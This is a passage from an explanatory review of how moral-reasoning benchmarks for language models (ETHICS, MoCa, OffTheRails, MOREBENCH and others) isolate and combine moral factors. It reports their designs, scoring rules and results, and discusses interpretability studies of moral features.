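Researchers still use ETHICS, but often only part of it and with different scoring rules, so their figures are hard to compare with those from 2020. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, uses only the short commonsense stories and leaves out any for which a model gives no definite answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) leaves out the commonsense part and samples 100 examples from each of the other four.

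*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged between 89.3% and 96.0% of ETHICS examples correctly, depending on the prompt. The scoring rule can affect the result more than the prompt does. In the virtue part of ETHICS, each scenario comes with five traits, and usually only one fits. A model that always answers "no" therefore scores about 80% if each answer is scored separately, but 0% if all five answers must be right.

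*JETHICS* (2025), which uses a Japanese dataset with similar categories, most closely matches the original scoring. It reports that GPT-4o scored 94.3% on commonsense morality and 93.4% on utilitarianism, but 44.5% on virtue, with an average of 71.3%. This suggests that clear commonsense cases had become easy but virtue questions, at least in Japanese, were still difficult. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Critics also dispute what a high score on ETHICS would show.

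The spread in GPT-4.1's results is a reason to hold the prompt fixed as well as the story. Huang and colleagues studied this with a small factorial design of their own. They gave 100 moral scenarios to six OpenAI models, asking for either step-by-step or free-form answers, and either leaving the choice of ethical theory open or prescribing one:

| | Any theory | One prescribed theory |
|---|---|---|
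| Step by step | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Answering step by step raised the models' scores by 7 points when they could use any theory, but did not help when they had to stick to one. A tester who had tried only one of these conditions would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about step-by-step prompts.

### MoCa: stories from psychology experiments

Psychologists had been writing controlled moral stories long before anyone needed them for language models. The team behind *MoCa* (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 papers in cognitive science. Most are about causes, but 62 of them, from four papers, ask whether an act was morally permissible. Two experts marked which of these factors each moral story contained:

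- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the agent uses personal force, such as pushing someone
- whether the agent benefits or only other people do
- whether the agent redirects the thing that causes the harm, such as a runaway train, or the people who suffer it

The team then collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. They kept the stories that divided people. If 40% to 60% of people said yes, the correct label was "ambiguous". This label applied to 29 of the 62 moral stories.

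GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 41.9% of the moral stories, more than any other model. This is a weak result, because always answering "ambiguous" would have matched 29 of the 62 labels, or 47%. GPT-4 did better on the stories with a clear majority. It scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, on the usual measure of how well a model ranks stories that people permit above those they don't.

The factor labels show where people and models differ. For each factor, the MoCa team subtracted the average rate of "yes" answers without it from the rate with it. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference for either. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's aversion to personal force. People were more willing to permit acts that also saved the agent, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 preferred acts that benefited only others. The team doubt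 that models should copy people on this point, and they present the dataset as a way to study such tendencies, not as a score to maximise.

An average difference of this kind can mislead in two ways, and the promise table illustrates both. First, it can hide interactions between factors. The act is wrong in two of the four cases where the agent keeps the promise and in one of the four where the agent breaks it, so on average breaking a promise makes an act 25 percentage points less likely to be wrong. That average combines one pair of cases in which breaking the promise makes the act wrong with two in which it stops the act being wrong. Release also has an average effect of −25 points, although it changes the verdict in only one pair.

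The second problem arises when the collection is unbalanced. If it contained only cases 3, 5 and 8, the agent would have acted wrongly in the two stories without a release but not in the one with a release, so release would seem decisive. But case 8 also involves danger, and the agent would have done nothing wrong there even without the release. A full factorial design prevents this problem because each factor occurs equally often with every combination of the others. MoCa's stories come from experiments with different designs, so its averages may have this problem.

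### OffTheRails: stories from causal graphs

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces OffTheRails, a dataset of new stories in a factorial design. The stories vary three factors: whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or inevitable, and whether it results from an act or from a failure to prevent something. Each of the 50 scenarios has a version for all eight combinations, which makes 400 stories and 600 contrast pairs.

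The researchers first draw a causal graph with slots for the agent, the action, the good outcome, the harm and any other cause. GPT-4 fills the slots, and a program then joins the resulting sentences into stories. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can improve a park, but the work will close it for a while and disappoint the residents. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if she does nothing. In the inevitable version, the city has ordered construction there anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans to renovate the park, and Noor doesn't stop it.

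Fränken and colleagues also controlled how much was at stake. They asked 80 people to rate the harms and benefits in ten scenarios, to check that the mild and severe versions differed as intended. They then used only the mild versions, because a severe harm can hide the effects of other factors. Another 100 people judged the 80 stories based on these scenarios, and each story received 20 ratings.

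People judged avoidable harm less permissible than inevitable harm, by an estimated 0.24, and harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, by 0.09. They were also more likely to think that the agent had intended the harm when it was avoidable or a means. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern in both kinds of judgement. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of whether the agent acted or failed to act. However, their interval for the effect on permissibility, from 0.02 to 0.15, excludes zero and is in the opposite direction from their prediction, which suggests that people may have found acts slightly more acceptable than failures to act.

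GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects in OffTheRails but not in MoCa. One possible reason is that many of MoCa's stories are about killing, while those in OffTheRails are about mild harms. Another is that OffTheRails balances the other factors. We can't tell from these two studies which explanation is right.

Changing one factor in the generated stories can also easily change something else. Replacing an act with an omission brings in a second person, the colleague, who does the harmful thing, so a reader may excuse Noor because the colleague is responsible rather than because she merely failed to act. In the avoidable version, readers may assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't. Fränken and colleagues mention both problems as possible reasons for their weak effects.

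GPT-4 also had trouble with the distinction between means and side effects. It could not reliably write both versions in a single answer, so the researchers requested them separately and people supervised that stage. Even then, it is debatable whether the harm to the residents is a means. Closing the park may make the work possible, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. The problem of closeness therefore also affects how a test story is labelled.

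### Moral Compass: features extracted from Reddit

Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass*, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025, work in the opposite direction, starting with stories and extracting the factors afterwards. They collected 13,576 posts from 28 Reddit forums in which someone describes a situation and is unsure what is right. Language models then filled in a fixed set of features for each post:

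- the action, who did it, whom it affected and which area of ethics it belongs to
- the consequence, how severe it was, how long it lasted and whether it was good, bad or neutral
- whether the agent's intention was good, bad or absent
- which ethical principles the action upheld and which it violated
- the verdict: morally right, wrong or grey

The researchers chose these features with a team of ethicists. Eight ethicists also rated the models' work on 32 posts and mostly agreed with it. For another 1,000 posts, the researchers compared the models' work with the most popular Reddit comments and again report good agreement. They accept that some posts may be invented and that checking every case would cost too much.

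For five of the features the models also supplied numbers, which a scoring algorithm combines as a weighted sum. The weights depend on the area of ethics and on the theory that the user prefers. Aijaz and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, which they treat as medical ethics. They give consequences a weight of 0.6, principles 0.3 and intention 0.1:

- sacrifice five people: 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.59
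- sacrifice one person: 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.23

A score counts as grey if it is close enough to zero. For medical ethics, the grey zone is ±0.2, but it widens when the three terms differ greatly in size. It reaches ±0.40 for the first action and ±0.26 for the second. Sacrificing five people is therefore wrong and sacrificing one is grey, whereas both would be wrong if the zone stayed at ±0.2.

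This is the additive model with adjustable weights and threshold, and small choices can change its verdicts. Elsewhere in the paper, Aijaz and colleagues use equal weights of 0.3 when no theory is specified. Sacrificing five people then scores −0.15, which is also grey, because the good intention now counts for much more.

The features also include a good deal of moral judgement. In the promise example, release from the promise has no column of its own. It would matter only if it led the language model to leave promise-keeping off the list of violated principles, and that omission already involves a judgement that the promise no longer binds. A tester also cannot change one feature and leave the others alone, because making a consequence worse may also change which principles the action violates. Aijaz and colleagues generated synthetic variants of the posts with small changes, such as how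 long a consequence lasts, but did so to enlarge the dataset, not to measure the effect of each change.

### Isolating one factor

The four datasets differ in who made the moral decisions at each stage:

| Dataset | Who chose the factors | Who supplied the verdicts | Can a tester isolate one factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Designers chose five areas; workers chose the details | Online workers and Reddit voters | Only by working out what each edit changed |
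| MoCa | Psychologists, in earlier experiments | 25 people per story | In matched stories, but averages may mix in other differences |
| OffTheRails | Researchers, from earlier psychology | 20 ratings each for 80 of the 400 stories | Yes for most pairs, though omissions add a second person |
| Moral Compass | Researchers and ethicists | Language models, with checks by people | No |

The best-controlled datasets are much smaller than the others and use more artificial stories. OffTheRails can show that a model responds to avoidable harm, but its three factors cover very little of everyday morality. ETHICS covers far more, but a wrong answer doesn't show which fact the model overlooked.

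Someone could try to combine these advantages by having a language model add factor labels to ETHICS. MoCa tested this kind of labelling on its own stories. Given a few examples, an early OpenAI model identified the moral factors correctly 70.9% of the time. A newer model might do better, but at that error rate a tester could easily mistake a labelling error for a misjudgement by the model under test.

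## How people and language models combine factors

Researchers can also use controlled stories to test whether people and models add up fixed weights for each factor, follow strict rules or let factors interact. The results describe how people and models judge, which may differ from how they should judge.

### Several deeds by one person

Some of the oldest evidence comes from psychologists who asked people to judge a person rather than an act. In 1972, Michael Birnbaum tested whether people judge someone by averaging their deeds. According to *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, he found that the judgement of someone who has committed two wrongs depends on both the average of the two and how much they differ in severity, and that the worse deed pulls the judgement down.

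An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from adding fixed weights. Suppose a mild wrong scores −2, a grave one scores −8, and the overall judgement is the average minus a quarter of the gap between the two. Two mild wrongs then score −2, two grave wrongs score −8, and one of each scores −6.5. Making one wrong grave instead of mild lowers the score by 4.5 if the other is mild, but by only 1.5 if the other is grave. The difference test therefore gives D = 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, whereas fixed weights would give D = 0.

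Two years later, Dwight Riskey and Birnbaum asked people to judge how commendable or reprehensible someone was, given a set of that person's actions. When good and bad deeds were mixed, the worst deed dominated the judgement and the good ones made up for it only partly. This fits neither a strict rule that one grave wrong makes someone a bad person, which would allow no compensation, nor fixed weights, which would let enough small kindnesses cancel any crime.

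Later studies cited in the same paper differ in their findings. Fiske (1980) found that people give extra weight to negative or extreme behaviour, and Johnson and Ahn (2021) found that a large good act offsets little more than a small one does. But according to Landy and Perry (2024), averaging is a good description of how people judge character from several traits.

Averaging and adding give different results when the number of deeds changes. Suppose rescuing a stranger is worth 8 and returning a lost wallet is worth 2. If the rescuer also returns a wallet, the total rises from 8 to 10, but the average falls from 8 to 5.

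### The Moral Composition Arena

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* applies this kind of experiment to language models. Its test, the Moral Composition Arena, has a model rate single acts and then people who have done two of them. The researchers collected 229 short descriptions, such as "a person who enforced a rule". Most came from published psychology experiments, and they added 80 examples of extreme virtue or wrongdoing. The acts cover five areas from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what people moralise about: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

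The model reads two descriptions and must say which person is morally better. The Elo system, best known for rating chess players, turns these choices into scores. Every act starts with 1,000 points. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the current ratings of two acts, the expected chance that *i* beats *j* is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If *i* wins, it gains 32 × (1 − p) points and *j* loses the same number, so a surprising win moves more points than an expected one. If both are rated 1,000, p is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984.

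To build the two-act profiles, the researchers had a language model sort the acts into five levels, from extreme wrong (−2) through neutral (0) to extreme virtue (+2). In each of the five areas, they drew one act at random from each level except neutral. They then made a profile from every pair of these 20 acts that came from different areas, which gave 160 profiles. Three people also rated all 229 acts as a check on the model, and their median rating matched the model's level for 90% of them.

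Ten models took the test in May 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 Flash and Qwen3 Max. They made 29,134 choices, of which 17,134 were between single acts and 12,000 between profiles.

On average, the sum of two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of the profiles. The sum could explain about as much if the ratings followed a very different rule, so this result is not strong support for the additive model. For example, suppose a judge scores each profile only by the level of the worse of its two acts. Across the 160 profiles, the sum of the two levels would explain 72% of the variance in this judge's scores.

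A better test compares profiles whose acts have the same total:

| Profile | Average sum of the two acts' ratings | Average rating of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2,119.0 | 1,098.4 |
| two minor virtues | 2,120.1 | 1,063.4 |

The totals are almost equal, but the person with the extreme virtue rates 35 Elo points higher. The effect is small, since a 35-point lead means a 55% chance of winning, but it appeared in all ten models. The researchers call it an extremity premium. It also rules out the possibility that the models look only at the worse act, because they would then prefer the person with two minor virtues.

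The rating method could itself distort the results, because each act or profile took part in only about 15 comparisons. To check this, the researchers built a synthetic judge, a program that treated a model's act ratings as the true values, added them exactly and always chose the higher total. They then ran it through both stages of the test. With a perfect method, a profile's rating would rise by 100 points for every 100-point increase in its total. The ratings rose by an average of 97 points for the synthetic judge and 86 for the real models, so most of the flattening doesn't come from the method. The comparison is imperfect because real models, unlike the synthetic judge, are sometimes inconsistent.

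Flattening alone would leave the order of the profiles unchanged, but the extremity premium changes it. The premium remained in several checks. It was 35.4 points when the researchers allowed the profile rating to be a curved function of the total. Some of the levels were questionable. For example, volunteering to treat highly contagious patients in a deadly epidemic was classed as a "minor virtue". When the researchers regrouped the profiles by the human ratings, the premium was 36.9 points.

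Some set of fixed weights might still fit. The curved function transforms the total, but the value of each act still comes from its rating on its own. Suppose the four levels were worth −4, −1, +1 and +4. An extreme virtue with a minor wrong would then total 3, which is higher than the 2 for two minor virtues. Two minor wrongs would total −2, which is higher than the −3 for an extreme wrong with a minor virtue. The models' average ratings had this order too, although the single-act totals in that comparison matched less closely.

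Elo ratings could understate extreme acts in this way, because an act that wins every comparison gets no extra credit for how far ahead it was. When the researchers removed profiles containing acts that had won or lost every comparison, the premium rose to 42.6 points, but this deals with only the most obvious cases. The study shows that a model's ratings of single acts, taken as they stand, do not add up to its ratings of people. Showing that no fixed weights fit would require applying the difference test to the profile ratings.

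The researchers also gave 25 people a questionnaire that included ten chosen comparisons. In five of these, one profile had a much higher total, and people agreed with the models in 91% of their choices. The other five compared a profile combining an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with a profile combining two minor virtues. All ten models ranked the same profile higher in each of these, but people agreed with them in only 62% of choices. A majority of people agreed with the models on every comparison, but with so few participants, 62% does not differ reliably from an even split. The models agreed with each other much more than people did on these five comparisons, which matter most for the rule of combination.

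The arena tests judgements of persons, not of single acts. The two acts in a profile come from separate episodes, so neither can excuse or cancel the other, whereas in the promise table danger changes whether breaking the promise is wrong. An additive rule can therefore fit the arena's judgements more easily, and even a perfect fit would not show that a model adds up the factors of one act. The arena also can't distinguish adding from averaging, because the average of two acts' values is always half their total.

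### Exceptions to a familiar rule

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied single acts by asking people when someone may cut in line. At a deli, a customer who has dropped a soup spoon or only wants tap water can probably skip the line. A customer who wants a soda probably can't, even if serving it takes no longer than pouring the water.

The study recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each person read about one setting: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). Participants judged whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also estimated how long it would delay the line, how much it would benefit the person cutting in and harm the others, and what would happen if people could always cut in for that reason. The researchers separately marked the cases that obviously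 broke a simple version of the rule, such as "you must wait if you intend to buy something".

These measures reflect three ways of judging. People can apply the rule, compare the outcomes, or ask whether everyone could agree to let people act this way. Awad and colleagues propose that people usually follow the rule when they think quickly, and think more slowly about outcomes or agreement to work out when to override it. Outcomes in a single case may not be enough, as the soda example suggests. The soda and the water cause the same delay, but if every customer could buy drinks at the front, the line would serve no purpose.

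They represent such judgements in a computer by extending conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net consists of statements like "I prefer red wine to white wine if meat is served", each of which compares options that are otherwise alike. A similar statement about the deli might be "if the customer only needs a spoon, serving them now is better than making them wait", and the preference would be reversed for someone buying a sandwich. The extended network also includes the features of the scenario and people's estimates of its effects.

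A CP-net lets the effect of cutting in line depend on the reason for it, as holism requires, but with explicit rules. It can therefore describe people's exceptions whether or not people have such rules in mind. The choice of scenarios also limits what the data can show about interactions. The three settings have different numbers of scenarios, so this is not a factorial design, which would combine every reason with every setting.

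### Changing the context of a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how changes to a story make models more or less willing to break a moral rule. In one of their dilemmas, a criminal gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The study makes three kinds of change:

- consequentialist: state the benefit of breaking the rule, for example that it prevents greater loss of life
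- emotional: describe the suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams
- relational: replace strangers with people close to the agent, such as family

Not every change suits every story, so of the 302 basic dilemmas, 269 have a consequentialist version, 138 an emotional one and 178 a relational one, and 108 have all three. The study covered 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Each model answered each version 60 times, with three wordings of the question and both orders of the options.

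In the basic dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models tended to keep the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequentialist change had the largest effect on the models and the relational change the smallest. The order was reversed among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, who shifted by 12.2 points for the relational change, 10.5 for the emotional one and 8.3 for the consequentialist one.

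Models that gave human-like verdicts on the basic dilemmas did not always shift their judgements as people did when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the basic dilemmas, while OpenHermes 2.5, a model based on Mistral 7B, agreed on only 35%. But when the changes were consequentialist or emotional, OpenHermes was more like people than GPT-4o mini was in which dilemmas shifted its judgements most. Finding this difference requires testing more than one version of each dilemma.

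Models that were already more willing to break rules shifted by about as much as the others. One would expect this if each context had a fixed weight, but the pattern is in averages over many dilemmas. It could also appear if a context mattered greatly in one dilemma and not at all in another.

Sauter and Schirmer did not test combined changes, and they list this as a limitation. The difference test would need a story that is, for example, both emotional and relational. Each of the 108 complete dilemmas has four versions, so covering all eight combinations would take another 432 stories.

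It is also unclear which of these shifts are reasonable. Making the hostages the agent's family changes a fact that many people consider morally relevant. But the consequentialist and emotional versions are meant to make the outcomes more prominent without changing them. If they do, no factor has changed, and a consistent verdict function would give the same answer. The study also has no versions with morally irrelevant changes, so it can't show how much a model's answers would shift when any detail is added, even an irrelevant one.

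### Testing for a stable ranking

If every moral violation has a fixed score, the scores rank the violations. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices fit any such ranking. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Their example is a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. An AI system choosing military targets judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tanks, that destroying the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making the civilians watch.

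The test used five models, all with step-by-step reasoning turned off: Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models compared one-sentence stories, each about a violation of one of seven values: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The stories were sorted by severity into six groups of seven, and each group made 21 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability the model assigned to each answer directly, instead of estimating it from repeated trials.

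They applied three standards:

| Standard | What the probabilities must fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, with a probability of at least 0.5 for the worse violation in every pair | 36 |
| High certainty | The same, but with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 |
| Random utility | A mixture of rankings, with the model drawing one of them for each choice | 13 |

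Thirty-six sets met the first standard, far more than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, the results would form a ranking only about once in 416 attempts. GPT-5.2 was the most orderly model, meeting the first standard in ten of its 12 sets and the second in six.

But reversing the order in which the two stories appeared changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. With one group of stories, it moved physical harm from worst to second-least bad in Grok's ranking. Choosing by position could even create a ranking. If stories about care always came before those about loyalty, and both always came before those about sanctity, a model could always choose the first story and its choices would be perfectly transitive.

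Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues also put these two at the ends. Yet the models' averaged rankings matched none of their separate sets. An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen:

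| | x chosen as worse than y | y chosen as worse than z | x chosen as worse than z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Set 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Set 1 contains a cycle in which x is worse than y, y is worse than z, and z is worse than x. Set 2 contains the opposite cycle. The averages do not show either cycle and rank x as worst, then y, then z. The average effects in MoCa and in Sauter and Schirmer's study may likewise not hold in individual cases.

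A cycle within one set is evidence against any account that gives each violation a fixed score, whether the score comes from weights or from strict priorities. It does not refute holism, because in Dietrich and List's framework the properties that matter can depend on the available options, as in the example of the polite guest and the cake. But hardly anyone would defend a moral verdict that changes with the order of two sentences. Passing the test is not evidence for addition, because each story contains only one violation and the model never has to combine two.

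### Inside the models

Other studies look for moral factors in a model's internal states. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature of the text may correspond to a direction in that space.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six simple classifiers, each to distinguish sentences about one moral value from neutral ones. The values were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and each classifier defines a direction. The study then used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of values. In one about care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained another classifier to distinguish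 the dilemmas from neutral text.

If a model represents a dilemma as a combination of the dilemma's two values, the dilemma's direction should lie in the plane defined by the values' directions. To measure this, the study projects the dilemma's direction, which has length 1, onto the plane and squares the length of the projection. The score is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to the plane.

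In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the average score at the best layer was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes defined by two values that were not in the dilemma. These scores correspond to angles of about 70 and 78 degrees from the plane. Choosing the best layer raises the scores, but the gap remained in the averages over all layers, which were 0.091 and 0.039. Results were similar for the larger OLMo-2 7B and for OLMoE, which splits its work among many smaller networks.

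The two values therefore account for a real but small part of how these models represent a dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, but also mentions the simpler explanation of writing style, since the sentences about single values are plain statements and the dilemmas are short narratives. The study also can't show what rule the models use to combine values, because its classifiers detect moral subject matter and don't predict verdicts. A model that added fixed weights and one that followed strict rules could both score 0.118.

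A component that seems to respond to morality may also be responding to something else. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) consider whether such a component responds to moral content, to judgements of conduct by any standard, or to the word "morally" in the prompt. They tested 14 versions of open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 227 pairs of short phrases. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip, and some only described things, such as a harvest. The models completed each phrase with and without "morally" at the end.

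The researchers first tested attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied the output of one head from the better version of a phrase into the worse version and measured how much the model's answer changed. In each model, they had already identified ten heads that seemed especially important for moral answers. On the new pairs, these heads were no more important for moral judgements than for judgements by other standards. Their share of the total effect was the same for both when the prompt contained "morally", and 10% smaller for moral pairs when it did not.

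On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, removing these heads still eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between how the models scored acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% when ten random heads were removed.

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a model's internal state as a sum of a few learned features. The features that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about a moral act, and much less active for moral phrases without that word. The models did hold information about which standard applied. When they completed "is a matter of", they favoured the standard chosen by human annotators for 81% to 92% of the phrases. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction in the internal state that carried this information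 weakened moral judgements, but only by 2% to 11%.

These results suggest that the common part of the six moral directions may be partly a general sense of good and bad. In the 14 models that Liga and colleagues tested, a single direction shifted judgements of every kind, including judgements about the harvest. Reblitz-Richardson found almost no common part among six non-moral directions, such as those for tense and topic, but did not test whether emotionally charged language in general would produce one.

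An additive model would need something like this direction to keep a running total. But each of the 227 pairs differs in only one respect, so the study does not show whether two considerations add up along it. Sauter and Schirmer came closer to testing this in Llama 3.1 8B, where they extracted a direction for each of their three contexts. Adding a direction to the model's internal state strengthened the effect of that context, and subtracting it weakened the effect. This steering lowered scores on other benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points. They steered each context separately, so a test for an interaction inside the model would still need to add two directions at once and compare the result with the two separate shifts.

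## What a correct verdict shows

A language model that judges all eight promise stories correctly may be responding to the facts that matter. It may also have met similar stories in training, or have learned that an unconscious neighbour usually appears alongside an excuse. The verdicts alone don't show which of these explanations is right. Some researchers therefore hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, or score a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Critics argue that some of the best-known tests don't measure moral ability at all.

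### Stories that hand over the factors

In the stories about Maya and Tom, nearly every sentence supplies a factor or marks its absence. The writer has already decided what matters, and the model only has to combine the factors. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that almost the whole field works this way. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. By their count, only *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) by Hendrycks and colleagues gave models a raw stream of information, which came from text adventure games. Snoswell and colleagues compare the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

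All but one of the papers asked for verdicts. Other parts of moral competence received less attention:

| What the researchers did | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with reference answers | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 |
| Scored the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested how the model weighs the relevant features | 23 |
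| Tested whether the model notices that it needs more information | 3 |

Some of the 23 papers on relevant features based their results on how verdicts changed when the story changed. Contrast pairs work the same way. The pair for release shows whether a model responds to Tom's phone call when the story includes it, but not whether the model would ask about a call if the story left it out.

A defender can reply that the 99% is a figure of speech, since two people with the same facts can still disagree about almost every verdict in a table, and that a controlled test is meant to supply the facts. If a model condemns Maya even when the story states that Tom has released her, it is unlikely to do better when that fact is buried in a long message thread. But this argument applies only to failures, because a model that judges correctly when someone else has selected the facts may still be unable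 to select them itself.

### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested that ability directly. They gave each respondent, human or model, a story and five tasks:

1. Identify the morally relevant features.
2. Say how important each one is, with weights that add up to 100.
3. Give the moral reason why each one matters.
4. Combine the reasons into an overall judgement.
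5. Identify any further information that could affect the judgement.

The first experiment used 12 published stories, three of them from OffTheRails. Six models and 22 people with no training in philosophy answered. Another 590 non-philosophers then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

For the second experiment, the researchers wanted unpublished stories that did not make it obvious what mattered. They took 30 narratives from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and make other revisions, and had an expert in moral philosophy pick the best 12. These stories mix relevant features with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also answered, and 586 new raters compared the results.

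The study reports its results as log-odds, which convert into the chance that a rater would prefer a model's answer to the lay person's. For the first task, identifying the relevant features, the chances were:

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
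| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. The models did as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, and Gemini did better than people at identifying missing information. So the models were weaker at finding and weighting relevant features, the two tasks that are already done for them when a story is built from factors.

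Kilov and colleagues conclude that current tests may overestimate moral competence because they don't require models to find the relevant facts. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. The new stories bury the relevant facts, and they also couldn't have been in any model's training data. Most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. To isolate the effect of burying the facts, someone would have to write a plain and a cluttered version of each new story and show both to the same pool of raters.

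The comparison between people and models favours the people, because for each story the researchers kept the best of several human answers but used each model's first. They warn that differences in style may also have influenced the raters. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task, which may mean that training in philosophy adds little on everyday problems, or that lay raters don't recognise what it adds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, though the method would still work on them.

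### Scoring the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) checks a model's reasoning against a list of criteria. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, an AI system either advises a person or has to act by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed every list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria, about 23 per scenario, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For Maya's case, a list might give +3 for noticing that the neighbour needs help, +1 for suggesting that she ring Tom, and −3 for advising her to lie to him afterwards.

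Fourteen reasoning models took the test. The main results concern their thinking traces, the text that such a model produces before its final answer, or a summary of that text where the developer keeps the original private. One of the fourteen models, GPT-oss-120b, also decided which criteria each trace satisfied, including its own traces. These are the average shares:

| Kind of criterion | Satisfied |
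|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasons clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Explains how the considerations interact | 47.9% |
| Helps with the decision | 50.1% |
| Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives lower averages for some of these, including 41.5% for the third, but averaging the individual models' figures gives the ones shown here. By either set of averages, the models did worst at explaining how considerations interact, which is the step a verdict function performs. They did best at avoiding harmful advice, though a trace can satisfy a criterion with a negative weight by leaving something out.

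Unlike an answer key, the checklist can reward good reasoning for either conclusion. To test this, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the experts scored only slightly above half, a model that scores well below 1 may still be reasoning as well as a person.

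A checklist also rewards a model for mentioning many things. In most of the model families tested, the largest model did not score highest, and *MOREBENCH* suggests that smaller models spell out more steps. After a correction for length, the largest model led in four of five families. Scores barely correlated with results on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning. That could mean moral reasoning is a separate skill, or that the checklist partly measures how much a model writes down.

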